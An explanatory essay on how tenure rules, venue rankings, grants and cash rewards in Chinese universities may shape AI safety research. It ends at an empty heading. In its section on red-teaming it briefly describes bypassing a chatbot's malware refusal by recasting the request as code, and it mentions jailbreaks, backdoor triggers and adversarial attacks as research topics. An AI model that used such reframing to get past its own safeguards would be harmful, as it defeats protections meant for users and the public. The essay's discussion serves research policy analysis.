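# Academic incentives and AI safety research in Chinese universities

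## How Chinese university researchers are judged, and what counts as safety research

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that research groups at top Chinese universities were writing many of the country's safety papers, while its leading AI companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that the monthly number of Chinese safety papers had more than doubled within about a year.

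Unlike company engineers, who answer for a product, university researchers need publications, state grants and titles, all of which depend on other people's decisions. These rewards may explain part of the growth in safety papers. They may also favour methods that lead to good publications over practices that companies could adopt. Adoption here means a company's documented use of a method, dataset or test in training, evaluating or running a model.

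### From doctoral student to full professor

A computer science doctoral student at a large Chinese university may hope to become a full professor, and her supervisor is the first person to judge her work. He approves her topic, and his name usually goes near the end of the author list, so Concordia AI treats the last two or three names on a safety paper as the people who probably guided it. If his group studies attacks on chatbots, she will most likely study them too, whatever she thinks the topic will do for her career.

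Hiring committees look at where a candidate has published. Many universities rely on the CCF list, in which the China Computer Federation, the national computing society, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. The World of Chinese (2025) interviewed a woman surnamed Huang who had a doctorate from a top university and a single paper in a "C-level" journal. She called that "hardly enough to compete for faculty positions at top universities" and saw a postdoctoral post as her only route to such a job.

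If our student gets the job, she will be on an up-or-out contract, a fixed-term post that ends unless she wins promotion. Tsinghua University brought the idea to China in the 1990s. *The tenure track employment system in colleges and universities in China* (Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that 34 of the 39 universities in Project 985, a state programme for elite institutions, now have a tenure track, and that most universities with one allow five to seven years before the decision. The targets are mainly papers and grants, according to Cai Zhenhua, a public administration scholar quoted in *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities* (Zou, 2025). Meeting them may not be enough, because Chinese universities typically cap the number of places, while American ones generally promote everyone who meets the standard (Wang and Wang, 2024). Some universities hire several people to compete for one position,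 according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site.

Tenure can also depend on a funder outside the university. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, awards grants to projects it selects from researchers' proposals. Many institutions will not give tenure to anyone without an NSFC grant, according to *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy. A grant reviewer's decision can therefore settle whether a researcher is promoted. Starting again elsewhere is hard. Only 4% of the scientists who have led NSFC projects ever held grants at more than one institution, compared with 35% of elite American life scientists.

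Committees that award talent titles also judge a researcher as her career advances. A talent title is a competitive state honour for an individual researcher that brings money, rank and bargaining power. Academics call these titles "hats". One example is the top grade of the National Natural Science Foundation of China's fund for young scientists, which is worth 4 million yuan in most fields, according to the University of Hong Kong. Nature's *Why China should reassess how it rewards young scientists* (2026) criticises the system for putting too much weight on such titles. Once the researcher is a full professor, she approves topics for her own doctoral students, who need papers as much as she did.

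The path varies between universities, which are changing it in opposite directions. Zou lists several that have told recruits they will not face up-or-out. Tongji University in Shanghai made its rules stricter in July 2026. Times Higher Education's *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’* (2026) reported that Tongji's tenured staff now face a full assessment every six years and an interim one every three, and that failure can mean a pay cut, demotion or dismissal. The university had not said what it would measure.

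### How a paper gets into a top conference

Most sciences prize journal articles, but computer scientists judge quality mainly by publication in selective conferences, and a journal version is optional, according to Communications of the ACM, a leading magazine in the field. A major reason is that conferences decide within a few months, while a journal may take a year, which is a long time in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

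One of the most selective AI conferences is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. In the handbook for its main track, NeurIPS (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Authors upload a paper of at most nine pages, without their names.
2. Reviewers, who are other researchers and also stay anonymous, score it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give an overall score from 1 to 6.
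3. The authors reply in writing and the reviewers discuss the reply.
4. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews, recommends acceptance or rejection and goes through the decision with a senior area chair.

In 2025 the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about a quarter. The program chairs admit that the result is noisy. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), they say that they recruited many first-time area chairs and that even experienced reviewers may lack expertise in fast-growing topics, including language models.

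Reviewers do not have to rerun the experiments or read the appendix, so acceptance is weak evidence that a result will hold up. The review form also has no separate score for whether a company could use the method. Reviewers can credit usefulness under significance, and authors can now label a paper "use-inspired", which changes how reviewers should read the criteria. Still, an unoriginal filter that a company could quickly install has to compete with an ingenious attack on a chatbot, and originality is one of the four scores. The handbook also includes a warning to area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't".

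Other bodies decide how much an accepted paper helps its author. In March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that papers at NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects.

### Alignment, red-teaming and safety benchmarks

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In one common technique, people compare two answers to the same question, such as a careless and a careful reply to someone with chest pain, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones they prefer.

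Red-teaming is probing a model for harmful or unintended behaviour. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to write malware, get a refusal, then rewrite the request as computer code and try again. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated institute, published a framework for converting ordinary requests into code to test whether a model's safety training still works on them.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how safely models behave. SALAD-Bench, also from Shanghai AI Lab, includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. If one model gives dangerous answers to ten of them and another to forty, the difference shows up in their scores, which anyone can check and a later paper can try to improve on.

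A small group can build a benchmark or run a red-teaming study with little more than access to a model. That makes both attractive to a researcher with six years to earn tenure, even without any special reward for safety work.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *The State of AI Safety in China* defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack and compromise. Chinese policy documents often don't specify which meaning applies, and Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make it clear.

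Official usage of *anquan* also covers content security, or keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's output. China Media Project (2025) examined the standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and safeguards against 31 listed risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standards treats Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". A researcher who builds a better test for politically sensitive answers has done *anquan* research, and red-teaming in the regulator's sense, without addressing the risk that an AI system escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon.

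Analysts disagree about how far the political meaning dominates. China Media Project argues that it comes first, and that foreign analysts who see Chinese and Western views converging are reading too much into a shared vocabulary. Sheehan's best counterexample is the Communist Party's main policy document of July 2024, which called for AI safety oversight in the same passage as food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with online content in a separate section. Both can be right, since different parts of the state use the word for different things, and sometimes a single body does too. The 2026 priorities of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, include "agent safety" alongside data security and personal information protection, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who spoke to Sixth Tone for *AI Is Taking Off in China.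 So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), asks for precision about the term but thinks security work can be a building block for safety.

Anyone who counts safety papers has to decide which ones qualify. Concordia AI counts "frontier AI safety papers", which cover the safety of the most capable general-purpose models and some AI models for scientific research. The category includes watermarking, deepfake detection and resistance to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters inputs to make a model fail. It excludes data security, the protection of model files from theft, military weapons and, as Concordia AI acknowledges, many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

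This line can by itself produce growth in the number of frontier AI safety papers. A security researcher might spend ten years fooling small image classifiers with altered pictures, and none of that work would count. If he then tried the same technique on a large model that can read images, as a Tsinghua group did with Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, his new papers would count, though his interests and methods may not have changed. A broad count of *anquan* papers would have included his work all along and shown no change when he switched.

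### Two claims that need different evidence

The idea that academic rewards drive Chinese safety research combines two claims. The topic claim is that researchers take up safety because it helps them win grants, publish papers or get promoted. The method claim is that the same rewards then push them towards work that quickly yields papers and away from slower work that a company could adopt. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a professor who turned to safety out of real alarm about AI may still write papers that reviewers like, and a colleague who came for the grant may build a filter that companies widely adopt.

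Growth in the number of safety papers doesn't show that researchers have switched to safety, because nearly everything in AI has grown. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. China's part of the field has grown even faster. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the share of top AI researchers (those with a paper accepted at NeurIPS) who work in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. If a country publishes 1,000 AI papers, 20 of them on safety, and later publishes 3,000, 60 of them on safety, its safety output has tripled but safety's share of its papers is still 2%.

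A rising share of safety papers would be better evidence, but it would not be enough. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gave researchers everywhere a new object to test, prominent Chinese scientists began to speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and regulators began to require tests. Each of these could raise the share without any change in promotion rules. Supporting the topic claim would require a reward that changed for only some researchers, and evidence that they then moved towards safety. Winners of a safety grant and applicants who narrowly missed one would make a good comparison. The CAST decision on NeurIPS would not help, because it lowered the value of a NeurIPS paper on any subject.

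The number of papers is almost irrelevant to the method claim. Testing the claim requires comparing researchers under more and less pressure, looking at what their papers contain, whether the results hold up in a second test, and whether companies use them. Complaints about the pressure are common. Wang and Wang cite work arguing that young tenure-track scholars favour "quantifiable" output and drop topics that take longer, but of the 112 Chinese articles in their review, 105 were position papers and only seven were empirical. Universities that have abandoned up-or-out could provide a comparison, but an imperfect one, because most of those Zou names are outside the elite and probably hire different people anyway.

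Comparing Chinese universities with those in other countries would also help, because researchers at Stanford or Oxford submit their safety papers to the same conferences and face the same reviewers. If their mix of attacks, benchmarks and usable tools is similar to the mix at Tsinghua or Fudan, conference reviewing is a more likely cause than Chinese promotion rules.

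## What written rules say a paper is worth

The rewards for a conference paper depend on where its authors work. Chinese universities set out much of this in degree regulations, award forms and lists of approved venues, many of which rely on the CCF list.

### The CCF list

The China Computer Federation published the first edition of its list of recommended conferences and journals in 2010 and has revised it since, according to Liu (2026), in *我国学术期刊自主评价体系入选全球受信任期刊列表*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A personal website, NeverGpDzy, hosts the seventh and latest edition as *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*. The federation only recommends venues, but many universities do not count papers that appear anywhere else, according to a post about the list by the journal IRRJ (2026).

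Jishuzhan's *CCF评级AI方向整理*, a repost of the CCF list's AI section, lists seven conferences in class A. They are the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), AAAI for AI in general, ACL for language, and CVPR and ICCV for computer vision. Class B includes IJCAI, another general AI conference, and EMNLP, a large conference on language processing where safety papers often appear. AISTATS, which many statisticians respect, is only in class C. Security conferences have their own section, and a page of deadlines from China University of Petroleum (2025) lists NDSS, a leading security conference, as class A.

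None of the conferences in the AI section is devoted to AI safety. A researcher with a new way to detect deception in chatbots therefore has to either compete with papers on faster training and better image generation at a general conference or present the work as security research.

The federation decides on classes by committee. For the 2015 edition, it spent a year collecting nominations and having specialists in each field review them, then held a secret ballot, according to a notice on a Peking University website. Ten conferences and three journals moved up to class A that year, and none were removed from it. Three years later, the classes in AI had hardly changed. *2019版CCF推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录发布!AI领域七大A类会议,你认同吗?*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, collected complaints from users of the question site Zhihu, who wanted ICLR added to class A and IJCAI moved down to B, changes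 the federation eventually made.

Such a move changes how much the same paper counts. In May 2025 the computer science school at China University of Mining and Technology announced 16 new class A papers, nine of them at IJCAI, in *我院16篇论文被中国计算机学会推荐A类会议/期刊录用* (2025). It named AI safety (or security, since *anquan* can mean either) among their topics. Under the present list, the nine IJCAI papers would be class B. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that the downgrade did not reduce Chinese researchers' submissions to the conference.

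The list's 2019 edition recognised only full-length papers, excluding short papers, demonstrations and anything presented at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to conferences. Safety researchers often share early results at workshops. A Chinese doctoral student who does so gets comments and perhaps a trip, but she also has to write a full-length paper if she needs a publication that counts under the list.

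### What universities do with it

Peking University's list of recommended venues for its intelligence discipline, *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, includes every class A and class B venue in the latest edition of the CCF list and adds journals, several of them in psychology and neuroscience. Because it uses the latest edition, a vote at the federation can change Peking University's list too. IJCAI remains on the list despite its fall from A to B, which may be one reason people still submit to it.

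Other institutions have their own lists. In 2019, Tsinghua University drew up a list of computing venues, including cybersecurity venues, for setting degree requirements. The school of AI and automation at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan has a much stricter list of top venues. It counts papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and several other conferences only if the organisers chose them for a talk, and most accepted papers get a poster instead. A NeurIPS poster therefore doesn't count on this list, although the federation treats it as a class A paper.

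Universities that grade all their subjects on one scale have to rank conference papers against journal papers. Zhejiang Normal University counts a paper at a class A conference as an "authoritative journal B" publication. At Zhejiang University of Technology (2025), the information engineering school's catalogue for academic degrees puts *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and their sister journals in its first class and the university's own selection of journals in its second. Class A conference papers are in the third class, level with papers in the top band of the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, even though computer scientists regard NeurIPS, a class A conference, as one of the best venues in their field.

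The same school offers students on professional master's degrees, which prepare them for jobs in industry, several ways to qualify without a paper. They can use an invention patent, an international, national or industry standard, a specialist book or a major research prize. For example, a student who helped write an industry standard for testing chatbots could use it to qualify. A student who worked on a large contract from an outside client can apply to defend the work in public, but each contract can count for only one student. Of the rules described here, the one for professional master's students comes closest to rewarding work that a company could adopt, and most of these students are about to leave the university.

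Universities use venue classes for more than awarding degrees. Sun Yat-sen University's *研究生学术科技竞赛列表（重点推荐列表）（2026年3月修订稿）* (2026) gives graduate students bonus points for doing well in contests run by class A and B conferences. Workshop contests earn nothing, and if one conference holds several contests, the school divides the points by the number of contests. A student who did well in a red-teaming contest would have to check who organised it to know how many points it earned. Zhejiang University has a list for undergraduates, *浙江大学本科生国际学术会议认定名单(2026版)* (2026), which recognises three leading security conferences, CCS, NDSS and USENIX Security.

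A young professor's targets are in a contract that outsiders seldom see. Cai Zhenhua describes those targets as mainly papers and grants, so the lists used in degree rules probably matter there too. But promotion rules may differ from degree rules, and a promotion committee can depart from either. Universities do advertise their faculty's paper counts. Peking University has publicised that 13 of its faculty had each published more than ten papers at leading computer science conferences. Yang Yaodong, one of China's best-known alignment researchers, was third among the names it gave, with 14.

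### When universities paid by the paper

Chinese universities used to pay cash rewards for each publication. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 cash reward policies that 100 universities had issued since 1999. The sample included 25 of the 39 Project 985 universities, 33 from the tier below and 42 ordinary ones. The physics department at Nanjing University started the practice around 1990, paying $25 for each paper in an indexed journal. By 2016, rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 per paper.

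The average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016. The reward for a paper in *PLOS One*, which reviews work for soundness but not importance, stayed at about $1,000. For comparison, Quan and colleagues put the basic salary of a newly hired professor at around $3,100 a year. In 2016, ordinary universities paid an average of $63,187 for a *Nature* or *Science* paper, while elite ones paid $38,846. Of the 168 policies, 118 gave money only to the first author.

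Universities were becoming more selective about which papers they rewarded before the government stepped in. In 2002, Zhejiang University paid $525 for an article in the *Journal of Documentation* and $6,000 for one in *Nature*. In 2015, it paid nothing for the first and $45,000 for the second. 99 of the 168 policies determined which journals earned higher payments using a ranking by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which put only the top 5% of journals in each subject in the first band.

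The most famous recipient of cash rewards for publications was a Professor Gao at Heilongjiang University, who published 279 papers in one crystallography journal. Gao repeatedly found new crystal structures in the laboratory and reported them there. Between 2004 and 2009, Gao received more than half of all the cash the university gave out for publications.

This evidence describes past policies and only partly applies to AI, because the rewards went mainly to journal articles and Quan and colleagues gave no reward amounts for machine learning conference papers. They sampled universities whose documents they could obtain, since many policies were internal and some were confidential. They also did not test whether larger rewards led to more papers.

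### The campaign against counting papers

In 2018 the ministries of science and education and three other national bodies began a campaign against judging researchers only by their papers, job titles, degrees and awards. The education ministry soon added a fifth item, talent titles, and the campaign became known as "breaking the five onlys" (破五唯).

In February 2020 the two ministries went further. They told universities to stop paying rewards tied directly to papers in the Science Citation Index, and said such papers should not be a condition of graduating. Separate measures from the science ministry promoted "representative works". Under this system, a researcher submits a few pieces of work, often five, and the panel is supposed to read them instead of counting all of the researcher's publications. At least a third of the papers should normally come from Chinese journals. For applied research,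 panels were not to treat papers as the main evidence.

As written, this answers many of the complaints about the old system. But the science ministry also counted papers presented at top conferences as high-quality. Someone has to decide which conferences are top, and in computing the CCF list was already available.

Documents from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the number of works people submit has changed more than the way those works are judged. *2026学术青苗、学术新秀学院拟推荐名单* (2026), a school's list of nominees for student research awards, includes at most five representative results per nominee, as the reform intended. The first nominee, a doctoral student, listed five conference papers and marked three of them "CCF-A". The second put a journal's band in the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranking next to its title. A panel could still read the papers, but it could also use these labels to judge them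 quickly without reading them.

DORA (2026), an organisation that campaigns against judging research by the journal it appears in, reports that the academy discontinued that ranking in 2026, partly to weaken "journal centrism" and get evaluators to look at individual pieces of work. DORA regards this as a sign that Chinese research evaluation is maturing. The change is significant because many universities had tied payments to the ranking. Yet on 24 March 2026 another publisher released a successor that covers 22,299 journals and, for computing, 15 sets of conference proceedings. Jishuzhan's *2026新锐期刊分区表* lists which computer science journals had moved up or down, to help researchers decide where to submit. Removing one ranking seems to create demand for another, because a hiring committee with two hundred applications needs some shortcut.

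### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The value of a class A paper also depends on politics. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later, the China Computer Federation, which ranks NeurIPS in class A, issued a statement opposing the policy.

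CAST then refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. CAST also stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend and said the money would go to conferences that respected their rights, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

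NeurIPS quickly backed down. On 27 March its organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* explains that the handbook had linked to a US Treasury search tool with a broader reach. It was unclear at the time whether CAST would reverse its own decision.

Under the written rules, NeurIPS papers still count in most Chinese evaluation. CAST's exclusion covers one year's conference and applications for its own projects (Yicai Global, 2026), and CAST does not award degrees or promote professors. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page of 2026 deadlines, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, lists NeurIPS under rank A. The conference is also on Chang'an University's copy of *2026年博士后国（境）外学术交流项目《重要国际学术会议目录》* (2026), the list of important meetings for a programme that sends postdocs abroad.

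Researchers may have reacted to more than the text. A Chinese scientist who had been a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China, for *The AI Science Separation* (2026), that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that someone would later call the paper "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. This is one anonymous account, and it includes no figure for how many colleagues made that decision. The fear is still reasonable, because a researcher on a six-year contract whose papers will be judged by a committee in 2031 has to guess now what that committee will think of NeurIPS.

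The dispute also helped the case for Chinese conferences. The same scientist said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of several Chinese conferences about making them more competitive. In July 2026 a new conference, WAICA, opened in Shanghai under Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文* (Jin, 2026) reports that WAICA accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, about a fifth. Its papers can support applications for degrees, projects and academic ranks because the main indexes cover them.

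The federation would have taken years to rank WAICA, so WAICA turned to employers. Tencent, SenseTime, MiniMax and other companies agreed to give a student who is first author of a WAICA paper the same credit in recruitment as one with a CCF class A paper. This matters for the method claim because it means that some companies that could adopt safety tools also use class A papers to choose whom to hire. A student who plans to join Tencent therefore has much the same reason to write conference papers as one who hopes to stay at the university.

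### Why paying for papers can crowd out other work

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding a measurable task can do harm when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear writing, even if parents care about those just as much.

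A simple version for a researcher has two tasks, writing papers and building safety tools that a company can run. She has H working hours, spends p of them on papers and the other H − p on tools. Say that P(p) is the number of papers she produces and T(H − p) is how useful her tools are, and that each extra hour on either task adds a little less than the hour before. The university rewards each paper with w. Nobody rewards the tools, but she cares about them herself, with weight v. She wants to make

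w × P(p) + v × T(H − p)

as large as possible. She does best when one more hour on papers is worth exactly as much to her as one more hour on tools. If the university raises w, the hour on papers is suddenly worth more, and she moves time across until the two are equal again. She cares as much about safety as before and has become no lazier, and the tools still get worse. If v is zero she builds none.

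Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be best to reward the measurable one only weakly, or to pay a fixed salary. They also suggested giving the two kinds of task to different people. An up-or-out contract based on papers instead rewards the measurable task strongly, making w about as large as it can be. Under its master's rule, Zhejiang University of Technology starts to measure the neglected task through patents, standards and contracts. This helps only to the extent that these measures track usefulness, which is doubtful for patents.

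The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours, which they may not always do. A researcher who tests a filter on a company's real traffic may get data that nobody else has and write a better paper with it. A higher reward for papers could then encourage her to work with the company.

### An illustrative example

An invented example shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose two researchers each have six years to earn tenure. The first builds safety benchmarks and submits three papers a year. The second works inside a company on its safety testing and submits one paper every 18 months. Each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, and neither researcher resubmits rejected papers. The 25% figure is realistic. It is close to the NeurIPS acceptance rate for 2025, and a researcher's page at Beihang University gives rates of 26.6% for ICML 2026 and 17.6% for AAAI 2026.

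The first researcher makes 18 submissions and can expect 4.5 papers, while the second makes four and can expect one. The second has about a 32% chance of getting no papers accepted, compared with 0.6% for the first. Even if conferences accepted everything the second researcher submitted, the total would be four papers, fewer than the 4.5 the first can expect.

Suppose the committee looks only at a fixed number of representative works. The table gives the expected number of papers that count for each researcher. The last column shows how many times more the committee would have to value one paper from company work for the two researchers to be rated equally.

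| Works the committee considers | Benchmark researcher | Company-based researcher | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 times |
| Best five | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 times |
| Best three | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| Best one | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.5 times |

Counting at most five papers makes little difference here, because the benchmark researcher gets more than five only about 28% of the time. The limit matters more in a productive group. If both researchers can send each rejected paper to two more conferences, the benchmark researcher can expect 10.4 papers and the other 2.3. The limit then cuts the benchmark researcher's advantage from 4.5 times to about 2.2 times. A sixth paper adds nothing to the benchmark researcher's count, so they could use the time for slower work.

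Representative works can protect slow research, but only if the limit is low enough to bind or the committee reads the papers and values some of them several times more than others. A committee that gives one point for each "CCF-A" label does not meet the second condition. A researcher who has to choose five works may also write twelve and choose from those, in which case the reform has not reduced the workload.

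### Whether the rules favour safety

These calculations would be the same if the benchmark had nothing to do with safety. A set of questions on making nerve agents counts as much as a set on school geometry if both take the same time to build and appear at the same conference. The venue rules reward any topic that reviewers will accept, so they can draw people into safety only if safety papers are easier to produce or more likely to be accepted than papers on other topics.

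Small differences in writing time or acceptance rate would give a young researcher who noticed them a good reason to switch to safety, even without any interest in it. At a 25% acceptance rate, a researcher who takes four months to write up each paper can submit 18 in six years and expect 4.5 acceptances. If safety benchmark papers took three months each, the researcher could submit 24 and expect six acceptances. If they took four months but had a 30% chance of acceptance, the researcher could expect 5.4. The advantage would probably not last, since other people would notice it too and reviewers would tire of papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

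The CCF list may give some safety work a slight advantage. A paper on jailbreaks can go to ICML in January, to NeurIPS in May if that fails, and then to a security conference such as NDSS in August. A paper on faster training can go to the first two but not the third. Research on attacks and defences benefits most. Work on whether a model has learned the right goals is hard to present as security research, so it has fewer venues.

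The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence has its own ranking of journals and conferences, which Li reproduces in *中国人工智能学会(CAAI)推荐国际学术期刊和会议目录*. Like the CCF list, it uses classes A, B and C, and one of its eleven fields is "ethics and safety" (伦理安全). If universities adopted it as widely as the CCF list, safety researchers would have ranked venues of their own, with reviewers who know the subject and less competition from other AI researchers.

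## What state grants and talent titles reward

Under conference and journal lists, a safety paper earns as much credit as any other paper in the same venue. State funders can target a subject more directly by offering grants for it. If grants drew Chinese academics into safety research, calls for proposals should show when the money appeared, how much there was and what recipients had to deliver.

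### The first call to name alignment

In December 2023 the science foundation NSFC announced a small programme on the foundations of generative AI. Its guide for applicants, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, lists six research directions. Four concern how abilities emerge in large models, more efficient designs, cheaper training, and models for fields such as finance and medicine. The other two are alignment and automatic evaluation. NSFC planned to fund six projects, each with 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for one year from 1 March 2024.

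Under the alignment direction, NSFC wanted techniques that fit human values, work across many situations and withstand attack. Under the evaluation direction, it wanted standards, datasets and automatic ways to judge what a model writes. Harmlessness was one of six qualities to measure, along with accuracy, usefulness, logic, following instructions and handling long documents. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* identified these as the first projects on value alignment for which NSFC had invited applications.

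NSFC required applicants to have a senior professional title, which at a university generally means associate professor or above, and it excluded postdocs and doctoral students. An assistant professor on an up-or-out contract, who might need a grant to get tenure, usually could not lead one of these projects. NSFC did not ask for papers, finished software or a company partner.

Eligible professors could apply for alignment funding without giving up a chance at a larger grant, because NSFC exempted this programme from its usual limit on how many grants a senior researcher can seek and hold at once. Applications were open from 18 to 22 January 2024, only weeks after the announcement, which probably helped groups that already had some alignment work to describe.

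A one-year grant also favours research that produces quick results, though NSFC may not have intended this. A group that started in March could finish a benchmark in time for the NeurIPS deadline in May, or for ICML the following January. It would have more trouble tracking a company's safety training across several versions of a chatbot in twelve months.

This programme probably came too late to explain the first rise in Chinese safety papers. Concordia AI counted about six frontier safety papers a month from the spring of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the half-year before its May 2024 report. The funded projects had not begun for most of that half-year. Some researchers may have written papers to strengthen their applications, but they had little time to do so, and only six projects could win funding.

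### "No major state investment"

In January 2024 Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's finding that the Chinese state had not yet invested heavily in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans and pilots. The generative AI programme was too new to show whether this was changing.

By May, Concordia AI had listed three NSFC calls with some safety content. The first was the generative AI programme. The second had a total budget of 20 million yuan, and one of its 11 directions covered corrupted training data, hidden triggers planted in models, adversarial inputs, and tests of fairness and reliability. NSFC had issued similar calls in 2022 and 2023. The third, with the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom, offered 2.6 million yuan per project. One of its 19 directions covered large models for synthetic speech, including their value alignment and bias.

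If every direction in the first two calls got an equal share, safety would have received 1 million yuan from one and 1.8 million from the other. One speech project would bring the total to 5.4 million yuan, or about $750,000. NSFC spends roughly $4.5 billion a year, according to SCCEI, the Stanford centre, so safety's share would be about one part in 6,000. This estimate is rough, and the real shares may have been several times larger, but the total would still be a tiny part of NSFC's spending.

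But NSFC gives much of its money to projects whose subjects the applicants choose. A professor can propose a study of jailbreaks under the General Program, NSFC's largest funding category, without waiting for a call on that topic. A list of calls doesn't include such grants. Concordia AI's finding is therefore good evidence that the state had no large safety programme, but weaker evidence of how much state money safety researchers were spending.

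### What the 2026 guides ask for

The 20-million-yuan call was probably part of NSFC's programme on explainable and generalisable AI. *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) invited applications to the programme and placed uses in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics prominently among its priorities. The programme's 2026 guide lists poor robustness and poor interpretability, both long-standing safety subjects, as basic weaknesses of deep learning that researchers should address. But the guide's stated purpose is to support China's leading position in international scientific competition, and one of its three core questions is how to apply AI to science.

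For its "key support projects", NSFC wants applicants who already have good results and some basis for linking research with industry and users. This favours established groups and gives applicants a reason to build ties with companies, though NSFC doesn't say there that a company must join the project.

A much more demanding call came from the national major programme on AI, which, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), opened its first round of the year on 17 June. The programme's guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, provides for up to 43 projects, each lasting two years:

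| Task | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents for scientific research | up to 18 |
| Tools and datasets for particular sciences | 10 |
| Data collection from major research facilities | up to 10 |
| Storage and programming systems for scientific computing | 2 |
| Detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 |

Only the last task is mainly about safety. It deals with models that invent references, reverse cause and effect or propose experiments that nobody could carry out. The guide also mentions malicious outside tools and errors that grow as several agents work together. These problems are quite different from an AI system escaping human control, but an agent that designs laboratory experiments could do real damage if nobody caught its mistakes.

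The programme office requires the winners to build tools that other people can run:

- a toolkit that works as a separate service or a plug-in;
- a benchmark covering at least ten scientific fields;
- detection of at least 90% of false references;
- automatic detection and repair of at least ten new types of safety risk;
- a fall of at least 15% in the average hallucination rate, with no loss of general ability;
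- working deployments in three fields of research.

The list does not include papers. Three teams will work on the same task in what the guide calls a "horse race", so a method that works only on its inventors' own test set would be at a disadvantage.

This is the best evidence among the calls that Chinese state funding can reward practical safety work. But it is a small part of the programme, and the toolkit is mainly for a state platform for scientific discovery, into which the winners must integrate it. The code might also be useful to companies that run chatbots, but the office does not require anyone to offer it to them.

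A project must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan it receives from the central government. Few university departments have enough spare money to do this, so many would need funding from a company or a local government. The guide does not give the size of the state grants.

Provincial governments mention safety too, usually in passing. Hunan province's 2026 research guide lists the "built-in *anquan*" of large models in one line with new network designs, reasoning, machine learning, multi-agent systems and AI for science. *Anquan* could mean safety or security here, and the line has no targets of its own. By contrast, a chronic pain treatment project in the same guide must produce a device, software, at least one invention patent and an application for a medical device licence.

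In its 2026 guide, Jiangsu province asks for industry models that are "safe and trustworthy, compliant and controllable". The targets for the task include 20% better accuracy than a general model, answers within 50 milliseconds and about a thousand requests at once, all of which measure capability. A team could meet these targets with very little safety testing, and would have reason to cut that testing if it ran short of time.

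### How the sums compare

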